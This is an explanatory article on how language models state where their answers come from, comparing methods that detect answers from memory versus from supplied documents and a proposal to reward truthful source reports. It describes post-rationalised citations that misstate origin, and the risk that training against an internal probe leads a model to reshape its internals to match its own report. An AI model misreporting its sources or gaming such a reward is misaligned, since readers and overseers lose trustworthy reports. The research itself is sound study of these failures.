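# Using internal provenance signals to supervise what models say about their sources

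## What a model claims when it names its source

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many products built on these models answer questions from documents and attach citations, so readers can trace a statement to the page it came from. Researchers call the source that actually produced an answer its provenance. Models sometimes misstate it, and one proposed remedy is to use signals from inside the model to train it to state provenance truthfully.

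Suppose a user gives a model a document that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and asks for the capital of France. The model answers "Paris" with a numbered citation to the document. The answer is right and the document supports it, but the model had already learned this fact in training and would have answered "Paris" without the document.

The model writes a marker of this kind, called an inline citation, while answering. The user can also ask where the answer came from after receiving it. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) uses this same France question and calls the model's reply to the follow-up a source report. The paper treats this report as a claim about how the model produced the answer, which is separate from whether the document supports the answer.

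### Two places an answer can come from

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can recall unaided from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Its contextual knowledge is whatever is in the text that someone supplies with the question, such as the France document. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues (2022) define the terms this way in *DisentQA*, though they concede that "knowledge" may be too human a word for what a text predictor has. They also give a reason to distinguish the two. If someone asks a model who the president of the United States is, its weights may hold a name that a newer document contradicts, and the answer alone doesn't show which source it came from.

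Systems that cite usually have both kinds of source available, because they use retrieval-augmented generation. A search component picks passages from a collection and adds them to the prompt beside the question, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built such systems with Wikipedia as the collection in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and they listed provenance among the problems that remained open. The generator can still draw on its weights when it has retrieved passages. In one of the paper's examples, it writes a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway. A retrieved passage seems to lead it to start the title *The Sun Also Rises*, which it can then finish from memory. A single sentence may therefore draw on both sources, and then it can't be attributed to just one of them.

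### Support and origin

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) point out in *Cited but Unused* that a citation implies both that the passage supports the statement and that the statement came from the passage. Anyone can check support by comparing the statement with the document, but rereading the document won't show where the statement came from, because that depends on the computation that produced it.

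The names for these two relations come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Corroborative attribution links a statement to a source that supports it, whether by containing the same words, paraphrasing it or implying it. This relation doesn't depend on the model, so the France document would corroborate "Paris" just as well if a different model had written it. Contributive attribution links a statement to a source that helped produce it. Worledge and colleagues define a counterfactual test for this in terms of training data, asking what a model trained without a given document would output. In an appendix, they suggest applying the test to the prompt as well, by asking what the model would output without the source there.

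In the France case the model would still output "Paris". So the document corroborates the answer and, by this measure, contributed nothing to it.

That verdict is less certain than it looks. The weights and the document were each sufficient to produce the answer, so removing either one would not change it, whichever the model had used. If the document instead read "The capital of France is Tokyo", the same model might answer "Tokyo", which would suggest that it had been drawing on the document all along. The model's ability to answer "Paris" without the document therefore shows that its weights contain the answer, but not which source it used. Abbas and colleagues regard separating the information a model has from the information it uses as the open problem in this area.

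### Correct, faithful and plausible

Suppose, though, that in the France case the weights really did do the work. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, supply the vocabulary for what has gone wrong. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement. It is faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the document is among those the system retrieved;
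- the document supports the statement;
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation must therefore be correct to be faithful, but correctness is not enough. A document can also sway an answer without supporting it, in which case citing it fails the second condition.

The France citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation, in which the model answers from memory and then looks through the documents for something that fits, perhaps only by matching a word. Their example asks for the capital of Germany and supplies two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and one praising Berlin's nightlife. A model that post-rationalises may cite either. A careful reader can catch a citation to the nightlife document, but if the model cites the one that states the capital, its output is identical to that of a model that really used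 the document. They suggest that a faithful model that had answered from memory would cite itself or leave the citation out.

The word "faithful" has two senses in this literature. Many papers, including *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026), call an answer faithful when the supplied passages support it, which is only correctness in the sense above. The stricter sense comes from research on explaining models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes a plausible explanation, which convinces people, from a faithful one, which accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. In that case, a plausible but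 unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. A correct but post-rationalised citation is also plausible but unfaithful, since the model picked the document because it fit the answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by eye, because they end up grading plausibility instead, and that for similar reasons people cannot write training labels for it. They also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degrees, which suits a mixed case like the Hemingway clue better than a yes-or-no judgment.

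### Why origin matters to a reader

Support from the cited source is mostly enough for a reader who opens the source and can judge it. Someone who opens the France document and finds the sentence has good evidence that the capital is Paris, however the model produced the answer.

Many readers do not open the source, or could not judge it if they did. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes a medical system that recalls an answer about drug interactions from its training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. A patient who cannot assess a pharmacology paper will tend to assume that the answer came from the paper, and trust it for that reason. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about people who rely on these systems because they have little other access to expertise. They argue that such people get only an "illusion of verifiability" if the citations do not reflect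 how the system used the documents.

Even a reader who checks the citation can miss conflicting evidence. When a model works from the passages, one that conflicts with its answer can change that answer. When it answers first and then picks a passage that fits, the citation leads the reader only to that passage and not to the conflicting ones. Abbas and colleagues make the related point that a citation chosen after the answer automatically agrees with it, so a check for agreement passes even when the citation misstates where the answer came from.

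How to fix a mistake also depends on where the answer came from. A company whose chatbot answers from a policy document can correct the chatbot by correcting the document, but if the answers come from the weights, editing the document may do nothing. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with a story, based on a real case, in which an airline's chatbot assures a customer that there are 90 days to claim a bereavement fare. No such rule existed, and Air Canada ended up liable for its chatbot's misinformation. Brink and colleagues argue that knowing the provenance would have let someone verify the answer against official policy. Checking whether the policy supported the answer would have exposed the error even without knowing its provenance, so provenance would have helped mainly by prompting someone to check.

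Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call the citation marker "a promise about provenance". How often the marker is wrong about provenance varies a great deal with the model and the counting method.

### The proposal

If people cannot label which source an answer came from, the model's internals might provide those labels. The proposal is to read from the internals which source produced an answer, then reward the model when the source it reports matches that reading. This relies on a few standard tools.

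As a model processes text it computes, at every layer and for every token, a long vector of numbers. These vectors are its hidden states, also called activations, and later steps of the computation build on them. Answering from the France document and answering from memory may leave different patterns there. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from hidden states. In its simplest form it takes a vector h and computes

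p = σ(w·h + b),

where training on labelled examples sets the numbers w and b, and the function σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Brink and colleagues use a probe of this form to estimate the probability that an answer is parametric. For "Paris", a p near 1 would point to the weights.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, cautions that a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the hidden states, not that the model uses it. This matters in the France case, where the fact is in both the prompt and the weights, and the hidden states could carry traces of both.

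A probe's output is one kind of provenance signal, which is any quantity computed from the model's internals or output probabilities and meant to indicate the source used. Researchers often grade such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If the signal should be higher for memory, its AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen answer from memory scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from a document, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC does not determine the threshold for labeling an answer "memory" rather than "document", and when answers from memory are rare, most of those labeled "memory" can be false alarms even if the ranking is good.

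Once developers have a signal, they have two common ways to change what the model writes. One is supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on pairs of an input x and a wanted output y. It adjusts the weights to lower the sum of −log p(y | x) over the pairs, which makes the wanted outputs more probable. For example, Neeman and colleagues take a passage about Ukraine's borders, replace "Ukraine" with "Brazil", and train the model to give "Brazil" as its contextual answer and "Ukraine" as its parametric one. For source reports, the wanted output would name whichever source the signal indicates.

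In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer instead of being given a target text. A scoring rule assigns the answer a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Khan and Bhuyan study search agents whose reward came from checking the final answer against a reference. With that kind of reward, a correct answer such as "Paris" gets the full score whatever source the model cites. The proposal would also score the model's report of its source. When the signal points to the weights, the model would be rewarded for reporting "my own knowledge" but not "the document".

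The reward compares the report with the reading, though, while the reader cares whether the report matches the source. Write Z for the source the model used, S for the source the signal indicates and R for the source the model reports. Whenever R differs from Z, either R differs from S or S differs from Z, so

P(R ≠ Z) ≤ P(R ≠ S) + P(S ≠ Z).

Training reduces P(R ≠ S), the rate at which report and signal disagree. If the signal's own error rate, P(S ≠ Z), is small and stays small, a report that almost always matches the signal will be nearly as accurate as the signal. But the signal may come from the same model that is being trained, and the reward does nothing to keep the signal's error rate low. Training may reduce disagreement by making the report more accurate, or in some other way, such as by changing the internals until the signal matches whatever the model reports. In the France case,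 this second outcome would mean that the model reports "the document" and the probe gives the same reading, even though the answer came from the weights. *Copying Is Not Grounding* describes a similar failure with rewards for citing, in which models earned a reward for supported sentences by copying the passages.

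## Establishing by experiment which source an answer came from

To find out how often a provenance signal is wrong, researchers need to know Z, the source the model used, for many answers. They can't take Z from the model's own report, since they want to check that report. Instead, they can change the input and compare the outputs. In the France example, they can write "Tokyo" in the document and see whether the answer changes to match. A label of the true source obtained this way is called an intervention label.

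Abbas and colleagues turned the idea into an automatic procedure, which they call counterfactual value substitution. One of their cases shows the steps:

1. The model answers a question from retrieved passages. Asked when the Seljuk Empire began and ended, Qwen2.5-7B gives 1037 as the start.
2. A program finds a value that appears in both the answer and the passages, here 1037. It skips any value that also appears in the question, where the model could read it whatever the passages contain.
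3. The program replaces the value throughout the passages, including their titles, with a false one, here 1866.
4. The model answers the same question again from the edited passages.
5. If the new answer gives 1866, the label is contextual. If it gives 1037, the label is parametric. If it gives neither value, or both, the program discards the case.

The model again wrote that the empire began in 1037, and cited two of the passages. None of the passages still contained that date, so it came from the weights. When the program changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model answered that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is false but is labeled contextual, because the label describes only where the value came from.

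An earlier study, *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024), used almost the same rule. It counted an answer as parametric if the model still gave the correct value when the context stated a false one, and as non-parametric otherwise. A wrong answer that matches neither source would therefore count as non-parametric, whereas Abbas and colleagues exclude it.

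### How often the answer came from memory

Abbas and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for answers of several sentences. Each question came with five retrieved passages. The rates below cover only claims whose value the program could edit and whose second answer it could label.

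| Model | Claims from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% |

The four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory and for 93% to 98% of the claims they took from the passages, so a citation is almost no evidence of which source a claim came from. The two smallest models often left out citations, whatever the source.

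Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, though most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models, and the 3B and 7B models hardly differed. Model family matters at least as much as size. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory about twice as often as Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly the same size. On two other question sets, Qwen2.5-7B gave only four and three answers from memory, too few to conclude much.

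These rates are well below the maximum of 57% that Wallat and colleagues reported for post-rationalised citations. They planted words in a passage to see whether the model would cite it, and the 57% came from a condition meant to provoke such citations.

### Why a support check scores at chance

The usual way to test a citation is to check whether the passage supports the claim. Abbas and colleagues did this with an entailment model, a small classifier that estimates whether one text implies another, using whichever of the five passages supported the claim best. Its AUROC for distinguishing memory from context as the source was between 0.45 and 0.55 on all six models, which is about chance.

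They say this happens because a citation chosen to fit an answer automatically agrees with it. This explanation must be right for ordinary citations, and even a perfect checker would find no difference.

But the explanation doesn't account for the score they measured, because they ran the check on the edited passages, which no longer contain the remembered value. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the claimed value for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the cited claims from context. Searching the passage for the value would have separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the entailment model gave the claims from memory a higher average support score, 0.329 against 0.214.

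The chance score therefore probably reflects small classifiers' failure to notice a changed number more than a weakness of support checks in general. Larger models miss fewer of these changes. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) replaced the numbers in true claims with random ones and asked large language models to check the claims against evidence. The models in their main comparison, given instructions but no worked examples, rejected between 79% and 97% of the altered claims. A checker this good would probably do well on edited passages, but it would be no use on the originals because they contain no wrong number to catch.

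### Deleting parts of the context

A different approach is to delete part of the context and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, built a general method on this idea. They divide the context into d pieces, usually sentences, and write v for a list of ones and zeros that marks which pieces to keep. For each of several random choices of v, they delete the pieces marked zero and record f(v), the probability that the model gives to its original answer with what remains. They then fit a linear formula to the results,

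log[f(v) / (1 − f(v))] ≈ w·v + b,

with a penalty that pushes most of the weights in w to zero. The weight on a sentence is its score. In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, and two of the sentences accounted for most of the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect that when a statement comes from pre-training, no part of the context will get a high score. Abbas and colleagues ran the published method on Qwen2.5-7B's claims, with 64 deletions per claim. Its AUROC for provenance was 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605).

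One reason is that a document can state the same fact in several places. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, took facts that appear more than once in long reports and covered them with grey boxes. 86% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's correct answers stayed correct when they covered only the location that a benchmark lists as the evidence, compared with 31% when they covered every copy they had found. Across four models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, 41% to 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was covered but not when every copy was, so deleting one location would have wrongly suggested that these answers didn't depend on the document. ContextCite split its credit among the copies, and the listed location got about a third of the score it would get for a fact with no copy.

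Yuan and colleagues separate three questions. Covering one region tests whether that region is necessary, and covering all the copies of a fact tests whether the answer depends on that fact. Neither test answers the third question of which copy the model read.

A fact in the weights acts like one more copy, which no deletion from the prompt can remove. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested this in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*. They fine-tuned three models on a collection of cybersecurity texts, so that the researchers knew what had gone into the weights. Each test question came with six segments, three from those texts and three from documents the models had not trained on. The researchers ran ContextCite and three other attribution methods on each model before and after fine-tuning. The segment rankings changed considerably, with an overlap of between 0.34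 and 0.56, where 1 means identical rankings. When the researchers used the scores to predict which segments the weights already covered, the best method was right 52% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Their labels record what the models had trained on, not what the models used to answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own experiments.

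### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues also scored ten other methods against their intervention labels, computing for each the quantity it relies on. Several come from work with other aims. *SelfCite* (2025) rates the cited sentences E, taken from a context C, by two numbers:

necessity = log p(answer | C) − log p(answer | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(answer | E) − log p(answer | C)

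Necessity is high if the answer becomes much less likely without the cited sentences. Sufficiency is high if those sentences alone keep it likely.

*ConSens* (2025) removes the whole context instead. It compares the answer's perplexity (how unexpected the text is to the model) with and without the context. The score is 2/(1 + e^(−r)) − 1, where r depends on the ratio of the two perplexities. The score is near 1 if the context made the answer much more likely, near 0 if it made no difference, and negative if it made the answer less likely.

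The last family uses a single point in the answer, the token that carries the disputed value. *Attributing Response to Context* (2025) uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, to look for the context that caused a response. Abbas and colleagues applied that divergence to the model's predictions for the disputed token with and without the context. Their own signal is the change in entropy at that token when the context is removed. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

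| What the method measures | Method | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the whole context on the disputed token | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.789 | 0.671–0.900 |
| | Change in entropy | 0.788 | 0.697–0.877 |
| Effect of the whole context on the sentence | *ConSens* | 0.699 | 0.619–0.751 |
| | Sentence likelihood | 0.669 | 0.596–0.725 |
| Effect of particular passages | Sufficiency | 0.674 | 0.596–0.807 |
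| | Deleting one passage at a time, drops summed | 0.615 | 0.552–0.679 |
| | Deleting one passage at a time, largest drop | 0.613 | 0.541–0.667 |
| | Necessity | 0.594 | 0.521–0.692 |
| Support, or preference between answers | Entailment model | 0.514 | 0.452–0.553 |
| | TrustMargin, a comparison of likelihoods | 0.462 | 0.380–0.525 |

The top two methods are statistically indistinguishable. The useful finding is that both compare the model with and without its context at the one place where the sources could disagree. Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the signal, because most of its dozen or so tokens carry no information about where the date came from.

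But the labelling procedure supplied that place, which a deployed detector wouldn't have. When Abbas and colleagues scored every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers and used the most suspicious one, the AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.668.

### Knowing a value and using it

The best signals depend on what the model can do without the passages. Suppose a model gives "1037" a probability of 0.9 without the passages and 0.99 with them. The small change shows that memory could have supplied the date, but a model that read the date from a passage could produce the same two probabilities.

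To check how much this matters, Abbas and colleagues grouped Qwen2.5-7B's claims by whether the model could produce the value without any context.

| | Claims | From memory | AUROC of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model could produce the value unaided | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| Model could not | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |
| All | 425 | 35 (8.2%) | 0.776 |

The model followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 values it already knew. If researchers had removed the passages instead, as in the counterfactual test from the France example, they would have concluded that the passages contributed nothing to any of the 220 answers. By the intervention labels, that conclusion would be wrong for 191 of them.

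Part of the overall score of 0.776 thus comes from separating known values from unknown ones, which helps because most answers from memory are in the known group. The signal is weak within that group, where it has to detect whether the model used its knowledge rather than whether it had it. The 0.812 for the other group is uncertain because it rests on only six claims from memory. Abbas and colleagues decline to interpret some results for their smallest model because those also rest on six.

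The weakness occurs where a detector is most needed, when a retrieved passage agrees with what the model has learned. Ordinary retrieval tends to return such passages, and post-rationalised citations arise in exactly these cases.

Abbas and colleagues also tested signals measured with the passages present, and these did even worse. On five of the six models, the entropy and probability of the disputed token were no better than chance, because a supporting passage makes the model assign high probability to a value whether or not it had learned that value in training. However, they tested only output probabilities. Probes read hidden states, which may contain information that output probabilities lack.

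### When it pays to flag a claim

A detector with an AUROC near 0.78 might still be useful for warning readers about suspicious citations, depending on its precision, which is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory.

Let a false flag cost 1, and let a claim from memory that passes as sourced cost c. If a system flags n claims with precision p, it avoids a cost of c on pn of them and pays 1 on the other (1 − p)n. The net gain is

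n[pc − (1 − p)] = n[p(1 + c) − 1],

which is positive only if p > 1/(1 + c).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, c = 1 and precision must exceed 0.5. The highest precision Abbas and colleagues found was 0.45, on Qwen2.5-14B. At that level, 100 flags would catch 45 claims from memory and wrongly mark 55 sound citations, a net loss of 10. If a missed claim is three times as bad as a false flag, c = 3 and the threshold drops to 0.25. The same 100 flags then produce a net gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80.

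They argue that a missed claim is the worse mistake because it misleads the reader, while a false flag only prompts the reader to check a good source. With c = 3, flagging reduced the total cost by 32% on Qwen2.5-14B, 7% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3% on Llama-3.1-8B. It didn't help on the other three models.

Much of the difference comes from how common answers from memory are. If a fraction π of claims come from memory, and a detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, then

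p = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f].

Suppose a detector catches half of the claims that come from memory and wrongly flags 14% of the others. If 20% of claims come from memory, roughly the share among the claims scored for Qwen2.5-14B, the detector's precision is 47%. If the share is 8.2%, as it is for Qwen2.5-7B, precision is 24%, just under the threshold for c = 3, even though the detector ranks claims equally well in both cases.

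Abbas and colleagues report their largest saving, 46%, for Qwen2.5-14B with c = 5, which sets the threshold at 1/6. At that value of c, and with a fifth of the claims coming from memory, flagging every claim would already save 20%.

The same arithmetic would apply to training on such a signal. Suppose a model reports "the document", the signal points to the weights, and the signal is right in 45% of such cases. Rewarding the model for matching the signal would then push it away from a true report more often than from a false one.

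### What the labels depend on

All of these scores treat the intervention labels as the truth, and the labels depend on the edit. The main results come from moving dates by 18 to 40 years. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes on two models.

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
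| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model may reject a date because it is absurd, so the rejection doesn't show that the model ignored the original passage. This doubt applies to the Seljuk case, where the program changed 1037 to 1866 because it treats only numbers between 1600 and 2029 as years and multiplies all others. Abbas and colleagues accept that their procedure partly measures "resistance to contradicting evidence", and they regard the smallest change as the closest to a test of provenance.

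An older experiment shows how a large edit can change the source that a model uses. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. Without a document, the model answered 20 mg. With a reference page that gave 30, it answered 30, so the page had determined the answer. When they changed the page to 45, the model answered 45, but when they changed it to 300, the model went back to 20, its answer from memory. The substitution rule would discard this case, since 20 is neither the original value nor the false one. Where the model's memory agrees with the original page, the same return to memory would give the original value, and the rule would label the answer parametric.

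The strength of the model's memory also affects which source it follows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) studies prompts that draw out the model's own answer, for instance by having the model commit to it before seeing a conflicting text. Llama followed the text in 85% of cases when its memory of the fact was weak and in 54% when it was strong. The way the false value is presented matters too. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), replacing a bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely on all 31 models, by a median of 0.19. The number of worked examples in the prompt also has an effect. Abbas and colleagues measured a rate of 5.4% on Qwen2.5-7B with none and 12.6% with four.

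The first version of the procedure also changed the value in the body of each passage but not in its title, an error that roughly doubled the rates on Qwen2.5. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had 2029 in its text, the model could read 2016 from the title, and the program would record the answer as coming from memory. Of the cases originally labeled parametric (answered from memory), between 31% and 95% still had the true value visible in a title or in the question. Correcting the error lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, and for Llama-3.1-8B from 22.3% to 15.7%. Human judges who didn't know the automatic labels revealed the error when they disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, 15 of them because of it.

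The rates also exclude the 19% to 24% of records that gave neither value. If those answers came from memory more or less often than the rest, the rates are biased, and the procedure cannot detect this.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the false value but also mentioned the true one and remarked that the source seemed to be wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual because they assert the passage's value. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20%. Three people judged 120 of this model's answers without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 83% of cases, and in 15 of the 20 mismatches the answer gave the passage's value while objecting to the passage.

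Abbas and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at detecting the edit. Qwen2.5-7B objected once and the smaller Qwen models never did, but the evidence for an effect of size depends on one model, Qwen2.5-14B. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) replaced words in models' own earlier output and recorded how often they flagged a problem. The rate ranged from 1% to 46% across 19 models, and Qwen2.5-14B was among the three that flagged most. Its objections may therefore be partly specific to that model, and the number of ambiguous answers from a newer model would be hard to predict from its size.

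## Reading the source from a model's hidden states

A model's hidden states may differ depending on whether it read "Paris" in the document or recalled it from memory, even if its output probabilities are the same. To look for this difference, researchers need many answers whose source they already know.

### Building a probe from one source at a time

Brink and colleagues made a set of such answers, called AttriWiki, by ensuring that only one source could supply each answer. They took 20,000 Wikipedia pages and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and worked in four steps:

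1. They test what the model knows. For a passage about the Battle of Evesham in 1265, they check whether the model can name King Henry III as the king of England. They try a dialogue with a gap to fill, a direct question, and the passage itself cut off just before the name. If the model succeeds once, they count the name as known.
2. They leave only one source. If the model knows the name, a separate model (GPT-4o-mini) deletes every mention of it from the passage, so the model has to recall it. If the model doesn't know the name, the name stays and GPT-4o-mini deletes a different one, so that both kinds of passage contain deletions.
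3. They record the hidden states. The model completes an unfinished sentence that asks for the name, and they save its hidden states at every layer, both at the first token it writes and at the last token of the name.
4. They train a probe to predict the source from these hidden states, and test it on articles that it did not train on.

Brink and colleagues had between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. Tighidet and colleagues trained an earlier probe, published in 2024, on prompts that contradicted the model's memory. Brink and colleagues object that such a probe may detect how a model resolves a contradiction, and ordinary answers often involve no contradiction.

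Their simplest probe is a logistic one that uses only the last layer. A second version blends all the layers before it classifies:

h̄ = Σ α_ℓ h_ℓ, with α_ℓ = exp(θ_ℓ) / Σ exp(θ_k)

p = σ(w·h̄ + b).

Training sets θ together with w and b, so the probe also learns which layers to use. It put the most weight on the middle and upper-middle layers of each model. A third version replaces the last step with a small neural network, which can learn more complicated patterns.

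Brink and colleagues score the probes by macro-F1. For each class, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class that the probe finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. The table gives the probes' scores at the last token of the name, alongside the scores of two classifiers that saw only the passage.

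| Model | Passage text only | Last layer | Weighted layers | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65–0.66 | 0.854 | 0.948 | 0.955 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.66–0.67 | 0.904 | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.65–0.68 | 0.867 | 0.935 | 0.949 |

The weighted probe still scored between 0.91 and 0.92 at the first token, before the model had written the whole name. The text-only scores were above chance because the two classes used somewhat different words. Phrases like "born in" were more common in the contextual passages, and broad terms like "countries" were more common in the parametric ones.

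### What else the probe could be detecting

The text-only classifiers were not given the answer. AttriWiki keeps the answer in every contextual passage and deletes it from every parametric one, so a classifier that had the answer could separate the classes almost perfectly by searching the passage for it. Hidden states could easily carry a trace of whether the answer appeared earlier in the prompt, and a probe that detected only this repetition would score as well as one that detected the source.

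The transfer results have the same weakness. Without further training, the weighted probe correctly identified the source of 92% to 99.6% of answers from two other question sets. The SQuAD questions came with a passage containing the answer, and Brink and colleagues kept only the questions that the model got wrong without the passage. The WebQuestions questions came with no passage. Searching the prompt for the answer would again do about as well as the probe.

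Variations on SQuAD help narrow down what the probe detects. When Brink and colleagues paired facts the model knew with irrelevant passages, the probe classified 92% of the answers as parametric, so it doesn't merely detect that a passage is present. When the model knew the fact and the passage also stated it, the probe classified 87.1% of the answers as contextual, so it doesn't merely detect that the model knows the fact.

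The most informative variation used unrelated passages that happened to contain the words of the answer. A method that only searched the passage for the answer would get all of these cases wrong. On Llama-3.1-8B, the weighted probe got 72.4% of them right and the small network 54.1%, although both had classified about 97% of the ordinary SQuAD answers correctly. The weighted probe therefore uses something besides repetition, but repetition still often causes it to make errors. The small network, which had scored best on AttriWiki, did little better than guessing.

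Brink and colleagues also tried the weighted probe on ParaRel, where the prompt states something false and the label depends on whether the answer repeats it. Macro-F1 fell to between 0.77 and 0.81, still above the earlier probe's 0.64 to 0.76. Performance depended heavily on the topic, and on Mistral-7B it was 0.84 for geography but 0.37 for corporate facts, which AttriWiki hardly covers. These conflicts are useful for testing a probe, but a probe isn't needed to identify the source in them because a reader can tell from the answer.

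### Using the wrong source and making mistakes

A provenance reading could also help predict errors. Brink and colleagues gave models some SQuAD questions with a known answer and an irrelevant passage, and others with an unknown answer and the right passage. They compared error rates between answers where the probe indicated the appropriate source and answers where it didn't. The error rate was up to about 70% higher when a model appeared to rely on an irrelevant passage, but only about 30% higher when it appeared to rely on memory for an unknown answer.

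The second figure is surprisingly small. The model had already failed to answer these questions from memory, so it should be wrong nearly every time it ignored the passage. An increase of 30% would then mean that the other answers were wrong about 77% of the time (1/1.3), which seems high when the passage contains the answer. The probe therefore probably misclassified some answers that came from the passage. Strict marking may also have contributed, since it can reject "smaller" when the expected answer is "smaller houses".

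The comparison also doesn't show that the choice of source caused the errors, because a confusing question could lead to both. Many answers were wrong even when the probe indicated the appropriate source.

### Tracing an answer to a document

AttriWiki's probe distinguishes memory from context but doesn't identify which document the model used. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes MIRAGE, an older method that does identify the document and was designed to replace the citations a model writes for itself.

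MIRAGE begins by looking for tokens in the answer that depend on the documents. For each token y_i, it compares the model's predictions with and without them:

m_i = Σ P_with log(P_with / P_without).

It selects the tokens whose m_i is at least one standard deviation above the average for that answer. For each of these, it finds the token y′ that the model would have written without the documents, and computes a score for every document token c_j:

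a_j = ‖∇_j [p(y_i) − p(y′)]‖.

The gradient ∇_j measures how much a small change to the vector for c_j would alter the model's preference for y_i over y′. Researchers call this kind of score saliency. MIRAGE keeps the highest-scoring document tokens, for example the top 5%, and cites the documents they belong to.

MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on 1,144 short answers in five languages, after calibration on 142 examples. Without calibration, it agreed 83.4% of the time. An entailment model with machine translation reached 84.2%. On longer answers by the model Zephyr, MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for Zephyr's own. For LLaMA 2, the gain was small, from 26.0 to 27.6.

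However, the annotators had judged whether a document supported the answer, and an entailment model graded the longer answers in the same way. The scores therefore measure correctness, although Qi and colleagues designed MIRAGE for faithfulness. In one of their examples, Zephyr wrote that entering a code can prevent false alarms, while the document said that the code stops an alarm that has already started. MIRAGE cited nothing, and Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But Zephyr may have produced the sentence by misreading that document, in which case the document did influence it.

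MIRAGE also has trouble when the model already knows the answer, because its first step makes the same comparison as the output-probability signals. In the France case, m_i would be small, so MIRAGE would probably leave "Paris" uncited whichever source the model used.

### Detecting that a model has seen a document before

In May 2026, Yu and colleagues applied the with-and-without comparison to hidden states. They ran each model with a document and without it, and at each selected layer computed

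shift_ℓ = v_ℓ·(h_ℓ,with − h_ℓ,without),

where v_ℓ is the direction in which these differences vary most across examples. A logistic classifier on the shifts from 10 to 23 layers reached an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine models. Baselines based on how likely the model found the document's text reached only 0.55 to 0.60.

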